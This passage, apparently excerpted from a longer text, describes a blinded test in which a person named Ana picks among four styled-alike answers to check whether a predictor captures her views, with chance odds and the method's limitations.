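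Another partial remedy is to mix the prediction with alternatives. For each of 20 questions, the tester asks Ana to choose among four answers with reasons: the predictor's, the model's default, one based on the other nurse's letters and one from a different model. One writer puts all the reasons into the same style and length, the order is random, and neither Ana nor the person running the session knows which answer is which. If she can't tell them apart, she will pick the predictor's answer about five times. She would pick it nine or more times by chance only about 4% of the time. Sounding agreeable no longer gives an explanation much of an advantage, because the others sound agreeable too.

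If the rivals are obviously unlike Ana, she will pick the predictor's answers even if those are only roughly right. If all four are wrong, she may still choose one. She is also judging them by what she thinks now. The tester should leave this comparison until last, because once Ana has read four arguments about the flood barriers, nobody can find out what she would have said without them.
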